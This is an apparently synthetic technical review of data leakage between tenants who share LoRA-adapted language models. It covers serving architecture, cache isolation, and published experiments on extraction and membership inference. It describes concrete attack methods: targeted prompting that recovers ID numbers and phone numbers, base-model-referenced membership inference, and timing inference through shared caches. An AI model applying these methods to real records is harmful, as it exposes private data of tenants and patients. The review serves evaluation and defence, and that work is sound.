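# Testing whether fine-tuned adapters leak data between tenants of a shared model

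## Adapters, shared serving, and the routes by which data could leak

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that tailors a large language model to one customer's work, such as its contracts, support tickets or patient notes. The underlying base model stays the same for everyone, so a cloud provider can keep one copy in memory and attach hundreds of adapters to it, one per customer or department. A tenant is a customer, or a unit within one, whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same system.

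Large companies already serve many adapters on shared base models. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an unnamed company that had more than a thousand adapters in production in October 2025, with hundreds on each of its popular base models. Customers' data had been used in the fine-tuning. Each such adapter is therefore shaped by somebody's private records, and it sits on machines that answer other people's requests. The builders of serving software have mostly left aside the question of whether one tenant's data can reach another through the adapters, the shared model or the software itself. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) surveyed 62 serving systems and found that only one had trust among its design goals.

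### How an adapter changes a model

The commonest kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, big tables of numbers that multiply the model's inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves the pretrained matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

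W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r sets the adapter's size. For an input x, the adapted layer computes W₀x + BAx, the sum of the base model's contribution and the adapter's. Training begins with B at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. Any difference BA later makes to the answers comes from training on that tenant's records.

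A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 4096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the full matrix. Rank 16 is realistic. Kliukovkin examined 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven widely used base models and found a median rank of 16.

A real adapter corrects many matrices at once, and three quarters of the adapters in the census cover all seven main matrices in each layer of the model. The median adapter file for a base model of 8 billion parameters is 160 MiB. That is tiny compared with the model, but ten thousand records of two thousand characters each come to only about 20 megabytes of plain text. An adapter's small size therefore does not rule out its holding individual records.

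### Merged and unmerged serving

An operator can merge a LoRA adapter into the base model or keep the two separate. In merged serving, the operator computes W₀ + BA once, stores the result and runs it like any other model. This adds no time per request, but every adapter needs a full copy of the model. Hu and colleagues calculated the storage difference for GPT-3, whose weights take up 350 GB. A hundred merged copies need about 35 TB, while one base model plus a hundred separate adapters of 35 MB each needs about 354 GB.

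Merging also makes batching harder. Serving software saves time by running many requests through the model together, which works only if they all use the same weights. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) and *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) therefore describe systems that leave adapters unmerged. The server keeps one copy of W₀, multiplies the whole mixed batch by it, and then adds the small correction from each request's own adapter. In the example above, the correction takes less than one percent as many multiplications as W₀. Sheng and colleagues reported serving thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor (GPU) with little overhead.

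Providers may well use both. At the company that Jaiswal and colleagues studied, the five busiest adapters of one model took more than 70% of its requests in one region, which is enough traffic to justify merging them and giving them dedicated servers. The remaining adapters each drew well under 1% and had to share. A merged model on its own server is better isolated because it shares no batches or memory with other tenants, though it may still use cache storage that other servers use. Most tenants have too little traffic for this arrangement, so they share servers closely.

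### One request through a shared server

A request to an unmerged server takes roughly this path, though details differ between systems. A tenant's application sends a prompt and the name of an adapter. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, that name goes in the field that would otherwise name a model (*LoRA Adapters*, vLLM documentation). The server finds the adapter and, if its weights are not yet on the GPU, copies them there from main memory. The scheduler then adds the request to the running batch, alongside those of other tenants. S-LoRA updates the batch token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so a new request joins as soon as there is room and leaves when its answer is complete.

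Next, in the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt and computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache. In the decoding phase, the model produces the answer one token at a time, reading the KV cache at each step instead of reprocessing the prompt. The KV cache is therefore a numerical record of the tenant's prompt and the answer so far. S-LoRA stores the cache and the adapter weights in interleaved pages of the same GPU memory pool, and reuses those pages for later requests.

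Many prompts open with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. A prefix cache stores the keys and values computed for that text (the KV cache), so the server doesn't have to recompute them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine divides the cache into blocks and gives each block a lookup key computed from its tokens and everything before them. When a request finishes, its full blocks stay available for reuse until the server needs the space.

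Using tokens alone as the cache key is unsafe because the keys and values depend on the active weights, so the same prompt yields different KV caches under different adapters. vLLM therefore includes the adapter's identity in the cache key. A request can also supply an optional value called a cache salt, and only requests with the same salt can share blocks. The salt guards against a timing leak. A prompt that hits the cache gets a faster reply, so without this separation an outsider could infer from a fast reply that somebody else had recently sent the same text.

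Large deployments often add a shared cache tier, which stores KV caches outside any single server so that several servers can reuse them. Before returning an answer, the software must match the request to the right adapter, batch row, memory pages and cache entries, possibly on more than one machine.

### Why the data should stay apart, and three ways it might not

Suppose two tenants, A and B (unrelated to the matrices A and B), share a frozen base model that does not depend on either tenant's data. If each adapter comes from only one tenant's records and every request gets the right adapter and cache, tenant B's answer depends only on the base model, B's adapter, B's prompt and the random sampling of words. Replacing A's entire dataset would therefore not change the distribution of B's answers.

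Security researchers call this property non-interference. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, 2023) lists fine-tuning a separate model for each user as one way to get it. The argument doesn't depend on statistics or on how much training data an adapter retains. Even if A's adapter could reproduce every record in A's training set, B would learn nothing from it as long as the conditions held.

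The argument covers only the content of answers, not their timing. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the slowest replies to users of a small adapter took 84% longer to begin when a large adapter shared the server. A tenant may therefore learn something about its neighbours, at least their load, without seeing any of their data. The argument also does not rule out leaks of A's records to A's own users, who query A's adapter legitimately. If a company trains one adapter on the files of all its departments, the departments are the tenants that need protecting, and the condition of one tenant per adapter is not met.

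A's data can affect B's answers, or reach B or anyone else outside, only if at least one of those conditions fails. This could happen by three routes.

One route is for somebody other than tenant A to send requests to A's adapter or obtain a copy of its weights. The example request in vLLM's documentation contains only an adapter's name, a prompt and a few settings, and the server can list the names of the adapters it holds. An operator with several tenants must therefore check that the caller is allowed to use the named adapter. vLLM's developers also warn that loading adapters into a running server creates security risks and that production systems should not allow it outside an isolated and fully trusted environment. How much an intruder could learn depends on what the adapter has retained, so extraction experiments matter even when the serving code has no flaws.

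Another route is mixed state, where the serving software mixes up different tenants' data. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, describe a case that needs no attacker. The cache inside each server kept adapters separate, but the shared cache tier identified entries only by their tokens and some coarse facts about the model. A server working for one adapter could then load a KV cache that another adapter had produced for the same prompt, and continue from it without any error. Because the prompts are identical, the second tenant receives no unfamiliar text, but another tenant's adapter has shaped the answer, which non-interference rules out. The same path also lost the cache salt, which is more plainly a privacy problem because the timing of replies can then reveal which prompts others have sent. *LLMs in Cloud*, a review of cloud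 serving by Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), also lists leakage of prompts between tenants among the risks of shared memory and KV caches.

The remaining route is shared training, in which a component that all tenants use has learned from several tenants' data. A provider might update the base model on customer records or, less obviously, build a shared component from the finished adapters to save memory. Kliukovkin describes two such memory-saving designs. Compress-then-Serve re-expresses a collection of adapters in a common basis, and SALT trains a common centre that stays in memory plus a small remainder for each user. In both designs, B's effective weights contain terms that A's data helped to determine, and correct serving would not remove them, though this alone is not evidence of a leak. Access control and cache handling either work or fail in a given case, but this influence is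 a matter of degree, so somebody has to measure it or bound it with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what training produces.

### What can leak

The word "leak" covers losses of quite different kinds, and a test for one may miss the others entirely.

| What leaks | Where it resides | Routes that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The weights of an adapter or shared component, to the extent that training left it there | Access to the adapter; shared training; mixed state, if the wrong adapter answers |
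| The fact that a record was in the training data | The same weights | The same routes |
| Live prompts and answers | KV caches, prefix caches and the running batch | Mixed state |
| Adapter weights | Storage, main memory and GPU memory | Access to the adapter; mixed state, if software exposes the wrong memory |

Revealing that a record was used for training can cause harm even if none of its text leaks. If a clinic trains an adapter on the notes of patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's note was in the training set also learns the diagnosis. Precautions during training do not protect live prompts and answers, which may never have been used for training. The weights are valuable in themselves, and anyone who has a copy can also probe it for training text without facing the provider's rate limits or appearing in its logs.

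### Memorization and extraction

Memorization is a model's retention of particular training examples, as opposed to general patterns. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines it as the model assigning unusually high probability to a specific training sequence. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to output the memorized text in response to a prompt.

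An adapter can retain a passage even if attempts to extract it fail, because a model produces text token by token, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a 99% chance of coming next, the whole passage appears in about 61% of attempts. At 90% per token, it appears in about one attempt in 190. Cooper and colleagues found good evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorized sequences from books that it would produce with probabilities near 10⁻²⁷. Nobody could draw enough samples to see such a sequence. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that an adapter retains nothing.

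A successful extraction attempt can mislead too, because capable models also produce text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues had OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, complete passages from Wikipedia. When the endings were 10 tokens long, it reproduced passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside. They also repeated an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a given quotation. It worked as well on a remark that a basketball player made long after the model's training had ended as it did on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky.

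Their remedy is a matched comparison. The tester applies the same procedure to similar records that were certainly not in the training data, and claims memorization only for a record that scores above a threshold set by those controls. The number of controls limits how low a false-positive rate the tester can certify; with 99 controls, the lowest is 1%. The comparison is especially important for an adapter because contracts and clinical notes are full of stock phrases, many of which the base model could complete without the tenant's data.

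### Membership inference and its scores

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to choose between a training record and a fresh one from the same source. The attacker sees the chosen record, may query the model, and guesses which kind it is. A very simple attack guesses "training record" when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the record, is low.

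Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker calls a record a member if its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true members but also raises more false alarms. Two measures of this trade-off are common in the literature on fine-tuned models, including *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026). AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, is the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random other record. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. TPR at 1% FPR, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, is the share of training records that the attack detects when it wrongly flags 1% of other records, and guessing would give 1%.

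AUC averages over all records and thresholds, so it can hide serious privacy harm to a few users. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same overall accuracy, but the first completely exposes one user in a thousand, while the second is useless.

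Suppose an attack on an adapter recognizes 2% of a tenant's records with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, which most readers would take to mean there is no leak. Its TPR at 1% FPR is about 3%, three times the rate of guessing. At 0.1% FPR, its TPR is about 2.1%, or 21 times the rate of guessing.

Even TPR at 1% FPR can miss rare exposure. In the example with one exposed user in a thousand, it is 1.1%, hardly distinguishable from chance. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend much lower false-positive rates, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. But a rate of 0.001% means one false alarm per 100,000 records from outside the training set, and a tenant with a few thousand documents cannot supply that many. For adapters, a 1% false-positive rate is often a practical compromise, but a low TPR at that rate does not rule out the exposure of a handful of people.

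Average accuracy can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Carlini and colleagues tried the simple loss attack on an image classifier, where it was right 60% of the time. On the 1% of images where it was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it detected no members. Such an attack can show that the training set left a general trace in the model, but it can't be used to identify individual members.

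*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) notes from earlier work that the records that leak are often outliers. In a tenant's data these would be the unusual patient or the one-off contract, where exposure may do the most damage. Detections of outliers also need the most care. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports that attacks with few false alarms over a whole dataset can have false-positive rates up to several thousand times higher among non-members that resemble the records they flag. An attack may therefore be recognizing a type of record rather than the record itself, and checking for this requires non-member controls of the same type.

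## Experiments that try to extract training text from adapters

Researchers test how much of a tenant's text an outsider could extract from an adapter by fine-tuning a model on text they know, querying it, and comparing its output with that text. Their results for LoRA conflict. One team drew thousands of samples from LoRA models and found almost no copying, while another recovered nearly every digit of the identification numbers in the training data.

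All of these experiments query the fine-tuned model directly, and none involves two tenants sharing a server. They therefore measure what someone with access to an adapter, such as one of the tenant's own users, might learn from it.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes two earlier studies of fine-tuning, neither of which covered LoRA. In 2022 Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, tuning only the model's output layer ("head-only"), and bottleneck adapters, which are small extra layers placed between the existing ones. They measured leakage with membership inference and a score for planted secrets. Head-only tuning leaked the most, and the other two methods leaked about equally. In 2024 Zeng, Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for summarization or dialogue memorized more than models fine-tuned for classification or translation.

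### Sampling without a target

Wang and Li fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on scientific papers from 2023. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so those papers cannot have been in its original training data. They trained each model in three ways (full, head-only and LoRA at rank 16) for 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. To study duplication in the smallest model, they included up to 20 copies of each example while keeping the dataset the same size.

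They then drew 1,000 samples from each model. Each prompt contained only the start-of-text marker, so it did not point to any particular paper. An automated plagiarism detector compared the samples with the training set to find verbatim copying, paraphrase, and passages that restate the same points at a different length.

Under full fine-tuning, verbatim copying and paraphrase increased with model size, and paraphrase passed 50% when each example appeared 20 times. Under LoRA, all three scores stayed near zero for every model size and level of duplication. The scores for head-only tuning also stayed near zero, which reverses the 2022 ranking. The two studies used different measures, and Wang and Li's version of head-only tuning also updated the last two layers of the model, so the reversal is weak evidence about which method is safer in general.

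A plagiarism detector can miss loose copying, so Wang and Li also scored each sample by its similarity in meaning to the closest training text. They treated 0.8 as the threshold for a strong match. Most LoRA samples scored around 0.4 to 0.5, and very few passed 0.8 even with 20 copies of each example. Full fine-tuning began to produce nearly perfect matches at five copies.

The same paper extends the similarity test to two newer models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA on patients' questions and doctors' replies. Fewer than five samples from the fine-tuned 8B models scored above 0.8. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because there was no fully fine-tuned Llama to compare with. The similarity score is also a crude measure here, since the fine-tuned 1B models had a lower median score than the same model before fine-tuning. The median probably reflects subject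 and style more than copying, so the number of samples above 0.8 is more useful.

### Prompting for a particular secret

The experiments that do recover data from LoRA models start from something the attacker already knows. The clearest case is in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), a paper mainly about a defence. To simulate a leak of personal data, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai built Names2IDs, a dataset that pairs invented names with 10-digit identification numbers. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on 3,000 pairs with LoRA at rank 64 for 20 epochs. They then gave the model a name and asked for the number one digit at a time, adding each answer to the prompt before requesting the next.

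It recovered an average of 9.79 of the 10 digits over five trials. Since an incomplete number is missing at least one digit, at least 79% of the numbers must have been recovered in full. Random guessing would get an average of about 0.11 digits right before its first mistake. The numbers appear only in the dataset, so neither pretraining nor general knowledge can explain the result.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, used more natural text and far less training. They took emails from the Enron corpus, a public collection from a collapsed energy company, and mixed 2,000 target samples, each containing a phone number and the text before it, with 14,500 ordinary emails. Of the targets, 1,000 appeared once, and 250 each appeared two, three, four and five times. They fine-tuned two small models with LoRA at rank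 16 for three epochs, then prompted each model with the text before each phone number and let it continue with its most probable tokens. An extraction counted only if every digit matched.

| Share of phone numbers recovered | 1 copy in training set | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

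Al Sahili and colleagues report no result for the same models before fine-tuning, and either model could have seen Enron emails in pretraining, so these rates may partly reflect pretraining. A phone number in an email signature may also recur in other emails, so "one copy" may undercount how often the number appeared. But the rise from one copy to five is hard to explain without memorization during fine-tuning, since anything memorized in pretraining should have raised the rates about equally whatever the number of copies.

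Another experiment on Enron supplies part of the missing baseline. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) studied two models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Before fine-tuning, the models filled in at most 0.3% of the masked phone numbers correctly, even with all the surrounding text available. The phone-number test used different models, but this result suggests that phone numbers in Enron are hard to guess.

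Wang and Asokan also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. They trained for five epochs on 10,000 text sequences from the Pile, a large public corpus, using rank 64 for LoRA, and tested 100-token passages with 50 tokens revealed. When the revealed tokens were split between the two ends of the passage, LLaDA reproduced the missing middle exactly in 0.72% of cases after LoRA and 0.41% after full fine-tuning. Dream's rates were 0.34% and 0.14%. LoRA's rate was higher in both models, the opposite of what Wang and Li found.

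Results on Enron were mixed. With the same split context, LLaDA leaked 4.55% of email addresses after LoRA and 6.33% after full fine-tuning. Dream leaked 2.70% after LoRA and 0.93% after full fine-tuning, but the fully fine-tuned Dream models varied so much between training runs that this comparison is unreliable. LLaDA leaked phone numbers less often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, while Dream leaked them at about the same rate after both.

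A hospital study found much less. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned mainly Llama 3.2 1B, using a form of LoRA that stores the frozen base model at reduced precision. They used rank 8 and trained for 10 to 25 epochs. Their datasets included 26,306 German discharge summaries, from which the model learned to write follow-up plans. Patients' and doctors' names appeared only in the input documents, not in the answers the model was trained to produce.

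The researchers gave the model the 50 tokens that came before a name and took its most probable continuation. This recovered one name from the discharge summaries before fine-tuning and one after. It recovered none from 2,553 pathology reports in either case. On a third dataset, of synthetic financial documents, fine-tuning raised the number of correct names only from 3,402 to 3,601. These documents often reuse stock names such as John Doe, so many of the matches are probably lucky guesses.

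| Experiment | LoRA rank | Times each record went through training | What the attacker starts with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li, GPT-2 | 16 | 10 to 200 | Nothing | Plagiarism scores near zero |
| Segal and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 20 | A person's name | 9.79 of 10 digits on average |
| Al Sahili and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16 | 3 to 15 | The text before a phone number | 33.5% to 94.4% of numbers |
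| Wang and Asokan, LLaDA-8B | 64 | 5 | 25 tokens at each end of a passage | 0.72% of passages exactly |
| Szep and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B, discharge summaries | 8 | 10 to 25 | The 50 tokens before a name | One name, as before fine-tuning |

### Why the results conflict

The GPT-2 experiment and the phone-number experiment make the most useful comparison because their training settings were so close. Both used rank 16, the same learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) and the same dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training). The amount of training differed, but lack of repetition cannot be why the GPT-2 models copied so little. With 20 copies and 10 epochs, Wang and Li trained their GPT-2 models on a paper 200 times, and it did not turn up in the samples. Phone numbers used only three times in training came out in a third or more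 of cases.

The attack is a more likely explanation. If an adapter can finish any of 10,000 records once it has the first 50 tokens, an attacker who supplies those tokens gets the rest of the record. With an empty prompt, the attacker gets it only if the model happens to generate the same opening first, and there are vastly more plausible openings than records. Untargeted sampling can therefore miss nearly everything that such an adapter retains.

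Wang and Asokan's work shows that extraction rates depend strongly on the prompt, even when the weights stay the same. These figures come from full fine-tuning of LLaDA, not LoRA. With a fixed 50-token opening, the attack found 1.95% of the email addresses in the text that followed. It found 16.3% when the opening ran right up to the address, and 40.5% when the attacker had the whole passage with only the address masked, as in a redacted document. The sets of test passages differed somewhat, but the twentyfold range suggests that two research teams could report very different rates for the same model.

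The length of the secret also matters, because the chance of getting all of it right shrinks with every token. If each token has a 90% chance of being right, a 10-digit number comes out whole in about 35% of attempts, far more often than a 50-token passage. Digits are also easier to extract because there are only ten of them, so a small change from training can make the right one the most probable, whereas a sentence has many good alternatives at almost every word. Wang and Li were looking for long stretches of scientific prose, and their plagiarism detector would have found little to flag in a sample with one correct phone number in an otherwise new paragraph.

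The hospital study used known openings and short secrets and still recovered almost nothing, so these two factors are not enough on their own. The difference may come from what the model was learning to write. In the Enron and Names2IDs experiments, the secret was part of the text that the model learned to produce, whereas in the hospital study it was background to a different task. Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the model considerably more confident about the names in the discharge summaries, but rarely enough to make the right name the first choice. Part of that extra confidence may reflect familiarity with the style of the documents.

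Learning rates help explain why LoRA looks safer than full fine-tuning in one paper and more dangerous in another. Wang and Li used one rate for all their methods. Wang and Asokan set the rate four times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and Segal and colleagues set it ten times higher. In both of those papers, LoRA had the higher extraction rate on at least one test. On Names2IDs, extraction recovered 7.4 digits after full fine-tuning and 9.79 after LoRA, though the two runs also differed in number of epochs and arrangement of examples. Wang and Li's fully fine-tuned models matched the reference texts somewhat better than their LoRA models, so LoRA may have memorized less partly because it learned less overall. A fair ranking would compare the methods at equal performance on the customer's task.

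None of these studies ran both an untargeted and a targeted attack on the same LoRA model. That experiment would take few resources, and until someone runs it, the explanation above remains an inference from papers that differ in several ways.

The practical risk also depends on who knows enough to write the prompt. Names2IDs requires only a name, which almost anyone could supply. The Enron attack requires the text just before the phone number, so the attacker would usually need to have part of the email already. A colleague or a recipient of a redacted copy might have that text, but another tenant probably would not, unless the records follow a standard form whose wording is easy to guess.

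### Repetition, epochs and packing

Repetition clearly matters in the phone-number experiment, where Qwen's and Llama's rates both more than doubled between one copy and five. Llama's drop between three and four copies was only seven phone numbers out of 250, which could be due to chance. The single-copy result matters more to tenants, because it means that removing duplicates from a dataset would reduce the problem without solving it.

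Szep and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between how often a name occurred in the discharge summaries and how often their attack produced it, with frequency explaining less than 24% of the variation. Some of the most frequent names were in document headers, and the model memorized those only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

The two findings are compatible because the studies counted different things. Al Sahili and colleagues repeated an entire sample, so every copy strengthened the link between the same opening and the same number. In hospital records, a doctor's name recurs in hundreds of different contexts, and none of them necessarily becomes a reliable cue for it. A tenant who counts only how often a name or number occurs may therefore misjudge which records are most exposed. Repeated contexts, such as a form submitted five times, are probably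 the bigger concern.

The effect of epochs under LoRA is less well measured, since none of these papers reports the same LoRA extraction test at several epoch counts. Three epochs were enough to expose many phone numbers, and 20 to recover nearly all of the Names2IDs numbers. Segal and colleagues had first tried 50 epochs, but some runs became unstable. Comparing the 3-epoch and 20-epoch results does not isolate the effect of epochs, because the datasets, models and learning rates also differ.

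Packing may matter more than either, although the only evidence is one remark. Packing joins several short training examples into one long sequence to reduce the computation wasted on padding. When Segal and colleagues packed examples into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, memorization under LoRA fell too low for them to test their defence properly. They switched to 25-token sequences, each holding one example, and obtained the 9.79-digit result. They don't report figures for the packed LoRA runs or explain why memorization fell.

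One possible cause is that the attacker's prompt doesn't resemble the training data. In a packed sequence, dozens of other people's records come before most of the names, while the attacker's prompt contains only one name. If so, an attacker who imitated the packed format might extract more, and packing would offer less protection than it appears to. Packing does not prevent memorization in general, since the fully fine-tuned model was trained on packed examples for 50 epochs and still yielded complete numbers 73% of the time.

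Two tenants could train on similar data with the same rank and number of epochs but have very different exposure if only one uses packing, a common efficiency setting. A tester might also measure a packed training run and wrongly apply the result to an unpacked one.

### Rank and the choice of matrices

Lowering an adapter's rank might limit memorization because it leaves fewer parameters for storing training text, but the evidence for this is modest. *AI Safety* (Savine, 2024), a thesis on LLaMA-2 models fine-tuned on medical text about drug side effects, reports that memorization rises with LoRA rank and then levels off. Its tests combined membership inference with prompts made from the first half of training sequences.

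Szep and colleagues compared adapters of rank 8 (5.6 million trainable parameters) and rank 64 (45.1 million) on the discharge summaries. They gave the model the opening and the first letter of each name, and sampled 32 continuations. Each adapter produced 849 correct names in total, but the number of distinct names rose from 165 at rank 8 to 199 at rank 64, so the larger adapter exposed more people. This increase of about 20% for eight times the capacity is broadly in line with Savine's finding of diminishing returns.

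Wang and Li's results on GPT-2 show no clear trend with rank. Among settings with the same dropout, the highest similarity score of any sample was 0.70 at rank 4, 0.75 at rank 16 and 0.73 at rank 32, while the average was slightly higher at rank 4 than at the other two. They also varied the scaling factor, which multiplies the adapter's correction BA before it is added to the base model's output. In Llama 3.2 1B, a few samples passed 0.8 when the scaling factor was twice the rank and there was no dropout. Adding dropout lowered the similarity scores with little loss of performance. These effects are small, and Wang and Li measured them only with untargeted sampling, so they may not hold when an attacker asks for a particular number.

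Reducing the rank is unlikely to protect short secrets, as a rough calculation suggests. Three thousand random 10-digit numbers contain about 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. The rank-8 adapter in the hospital study, at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 11 megabytes, nearly 900 times as much. An adapter cannot use all of its space to store records, but space is evidently not the main constraint.

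How much an adapter memorizes may also depend on which matrices it changes. Each attention layer of a language model, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, has four main matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens influence the current one, and the value and output matrices determine what information it receives from them. Savine found that adapting the value and output matrices contributed more to memorization than adapting the query and key matrices. That fits their roles, since reproducing a phone number requires the adapter to supply content as well as direct attention.

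It is too early to treat adapting only the query and key matrices as a defence. Savine's finding comes from one model family and one medical dataset, and a tenant who adapts only those matrices may get a less useful model. The choice is also unusual, since most of the public adapters in Kliukovkin's census change all seven main matrices in each layer. Both experiments with high recovery rates, on Names2IDs and on Enron phone numbers, used adapters that changed all seven.

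### What a failed extraction can and cannot show

Wang and Li's procedure found plenty of copying in fully fine-tuned models, so its near-zero scores on LoRA models were not caused by a broken detector. Without such a positive control, a tester cannot tell whether a low score means that the model retained nothing or that the attack failed. The scores suggest that an outsider who only draws random samples from a similar LoRA model should expect to find little copied text.

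The number of samples also limits what we can conclude from finding no copied text. If 1,000 independent samples contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who drew a million samples would get about 3,000 with copied text. A tenant therefore needs to know how many queries the test used and how many a real attacker could make.

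A failed targeted attack can rule out more because it tests for known records, but only for the kinds of prompt and secret tested. In the discharge summaries, adding the first letter of the name to the prompt raised the number of correct answers from about one to an average of 46 over five training runs. The untuned model also improved with this hint, from 1 to 25, so roughly half of those answers are not evidence of leaked fine-tuning data. The rest suggest that the test without the hint, which had appeared clean, missed some leakage.

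Stronger prompts can also create false alarms. Szep and colleagues told the model it was recovering lost data, and counted any name that occurred anywhere in the dataset as a match. The count for the fine-tuned model rose from 1,604 to 46,186, but the untuned model, which had never trained on the hospital's records, reached 45,637 with the same instruction. Szep and colleagues concluded from the increase that the plain prompt gives only a lower bound on memorization, but nearly all of the increase came from prompting the model to write more names, many of which are common in German.

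## Experiments that test whether a record was in an adapter's training set

Membership inference can detect that a record was in an adapter's training set even when nobody can extract the record's text. It needs only small changes in the model's probabilities, such as the extra confidence about names that Szep and colleagues saw in their hospital models. But the attacker must already have the record, because the test scores its text.

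In most of these experiments, training records are harder to identify from LoRA adapters than from fully fine-tuned models. The best attacks still do better than guessing, sometimes by a wide margin, but they usually need more access than another tenant of a hosted service would have.

### Why the public base model helps

A low loss is weak evidence of membership because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose a form letter has a loss of 1.2 under the base model and 1.1 after fine-tuning, while an unusual clinical note goes from 3.0 to 2.4. The letter has the lower loss, but the note's loss fell by 0.6 and the letter's by only 0.1, so the note is the more likely training record. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's loss from the base model's loss removes the part due to how predictable the text is.

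LoRA makes this comparison easy. As Ran, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRA-Leak*, an adapter works only with its base model, and the description of a published adapter normally names that model. The attacker can then download it. A substitute reference model is less useful. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) attacked a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL and got an AUC of 0.895 with the true base model as the reference, but 0.789 with a smaller related model.

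Subtracting the base model's loss does not isolate one record's effect, because fine-tuning on a subject improves predictions for all text on that subject. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* reports that after full fine-tuning on 10,000 educational texts, the average loss per token fell by 0.393 on those texts and by 0.331 on similar texts outside the training set. About 84% of the improvement on the training texts was therefore unrelated to membership. Still, removing the base model from the paper's attack lowered its AUC from 0.837 to 0.569.

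A better reference would be a model trained on similar data that excludes the record in question. Lu, Patterson and colleagues trained eight such models for their attack in *Leaky Students* (2026). Few outsiders have enough similar data, and Ran and colleagues found that reference models tuned on a different news collection generally worked less well than the base model. Computing requirements may be less of an obstacle than they were. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes an attack on models that handle images and text. The attack needs only one training run because it estimates how LoRA weights would vary between different samples of data.

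These experiments assume that the base model is genuine; a tampered one can make the adapters trained on it leak more.

### Fair and unfair comparisons

Some early membership tests on language models were misleading because the members and non-members differed in ways other than membership. Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so researchers used text from before a model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members. Ran and colleagues note that a classifier could then score well from the text alone, without using the model. With a fair split, the same attacks on pretraining data performed close to chance.

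Fine-tuning experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers choose the training set. They draw members and non-members at random from one collection and train only on the members. They can also check whether the two groups differ by using a classifier based only on which words each text contains. In the window-based experiments, such a classifier had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, so the attack's success must have come from the fine-tuned model.

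Splitting a tenant's records into members and non-members takes more care than splitting public news articles. If a random split puts notes about one patient on both sides, the non-members will partly resemble training data, and the test may understate the leak. Keeping all of a patient's notes on the same side avoids that overlap.

### Fifteen attacks on LoRA adapters

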